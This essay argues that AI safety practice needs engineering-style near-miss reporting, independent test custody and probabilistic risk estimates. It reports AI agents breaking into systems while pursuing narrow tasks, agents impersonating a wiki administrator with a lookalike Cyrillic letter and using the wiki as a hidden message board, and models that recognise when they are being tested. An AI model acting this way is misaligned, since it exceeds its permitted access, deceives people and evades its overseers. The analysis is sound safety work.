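
A developer whose model fails an alignment test will usually change the model and try again. This is desirable, but each attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. If a test wrongly passes one unsafe model in ten, and a company trains and tests five unsafe versions in turn, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one passes. The problem is worse if the developers use the test results to guide training, since they may fix the symptoms that the test detects and leave the cause. The verification team for the delivery vehicle kept its plan from the developers for this reason. A company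 could do the same by keeping some alignment tests with an outside assessor and using each only a few times.

### Near misses

METR's 2025 review recommended that Anthropic track incidents. The earliest of the four break-ins happened about three months later, in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August.

Moody describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. They impersonated an administrator by copying the administrator's username and swapping one Latin letter for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before the public did. Other developers could have spent those months checking whether their own agents did anything similar.

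Engineers want near misses reported because the same causes often produce accidents later. Anthropic attributes the 2026 incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It says it had described both issues in earlier system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. So the company had already recorded the precursors as observations about model behavior. If it had entered them in a hazard log, someone would have had to ask what would happen if a model with these tendencies gained internet access.

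The cause people settle on also affects what they fix. Calvin recalls that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. If the misconfiguration had been the only cause, better isolation would have been enough to fix the problem. Air accident investigators are separate from manufacturers partly because companies tend to think first of the cause that is most convenient for them.

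Anthropic has disclosed near misses too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes several from August, including agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Few companies volunteer such incidents, and a company that does so alone mostly gets criticised, which is a good argument for requiring every company to report. Painter (2026), METR's president, told senators in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have actually observed from AI systems.

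### Are the numbers invented?

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from nuclear power and aerospace to AI. Assessors trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm in the world, then assign each harm a likelihood band and a severity band. They must record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate.

An obvious objection is that assessors will be making up the probabilities for a catastrophe that has never happened. Nuclear engineers have failure records for thousands of pumps, but nobody has a record of AI systems permanently escaping human control. Errors in the estimates also multiply. Suppose a catastrophe requires three events in a row, and experts give each a probability of one in 100, but the true value for each could be ten times higher or lower. The combined estimate is one in a million, but the true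 probability could be anywhere from one in a billion to one in 1,000.

This is a strong objection to using the final number as a pass mark, but a weaker one to estimating it at all. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on an assurance case about cyber misuse. They found it hard to quantify their confidence but thought the attempt could improve the case. An assessor who has to write down "one in 100" must think about what would make it one in ten. Anthropic's "low" and "somewhat unlikely" are also estimates, and they are harder to prove wrong than numbers.

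### Too much to ask, and too slow

Researchers also reply that requiring full understanding would in effect ban large networks, because no one can explain what every weight in one does. People already accept many things they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it reduces pain, and clinical trials didn't depend on knowing the mechanism.

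The comparison with medicine is only partly fair. A drug can't detect that it is in a trial, and the patients in the trial resemble those who will take it later. Developers can't rely on either condition with a general-purpose agent. But the engineers' practices don't require full understanding. METR reached a conclusion about July's models without it by assessing what they were able to do, though the conclusion covered only those models. A developer who understands less can still make a claim, as long as it is narrower or applies for a shorter time.

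The complaint that standards take too long to write is harder to answer. The joint committee on machine learning in aircraft began work in 2019 and was still aiming to publish its standard at the end of 2026. METR's reviews of July's models appeared in October and November. A standard written at the committee's pace would describe models that nobody uses any more, and it might require companies to keep running tests that newer models recognise.

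Rules about conduct go out of date more slowly than rules about networks. A company can report a break-in within a fixed number of days, or retest a classifier every month, whatever kind of model it runs. Aviation regulators required airlines to report cracks before there was a complete theory of metal fatigue.
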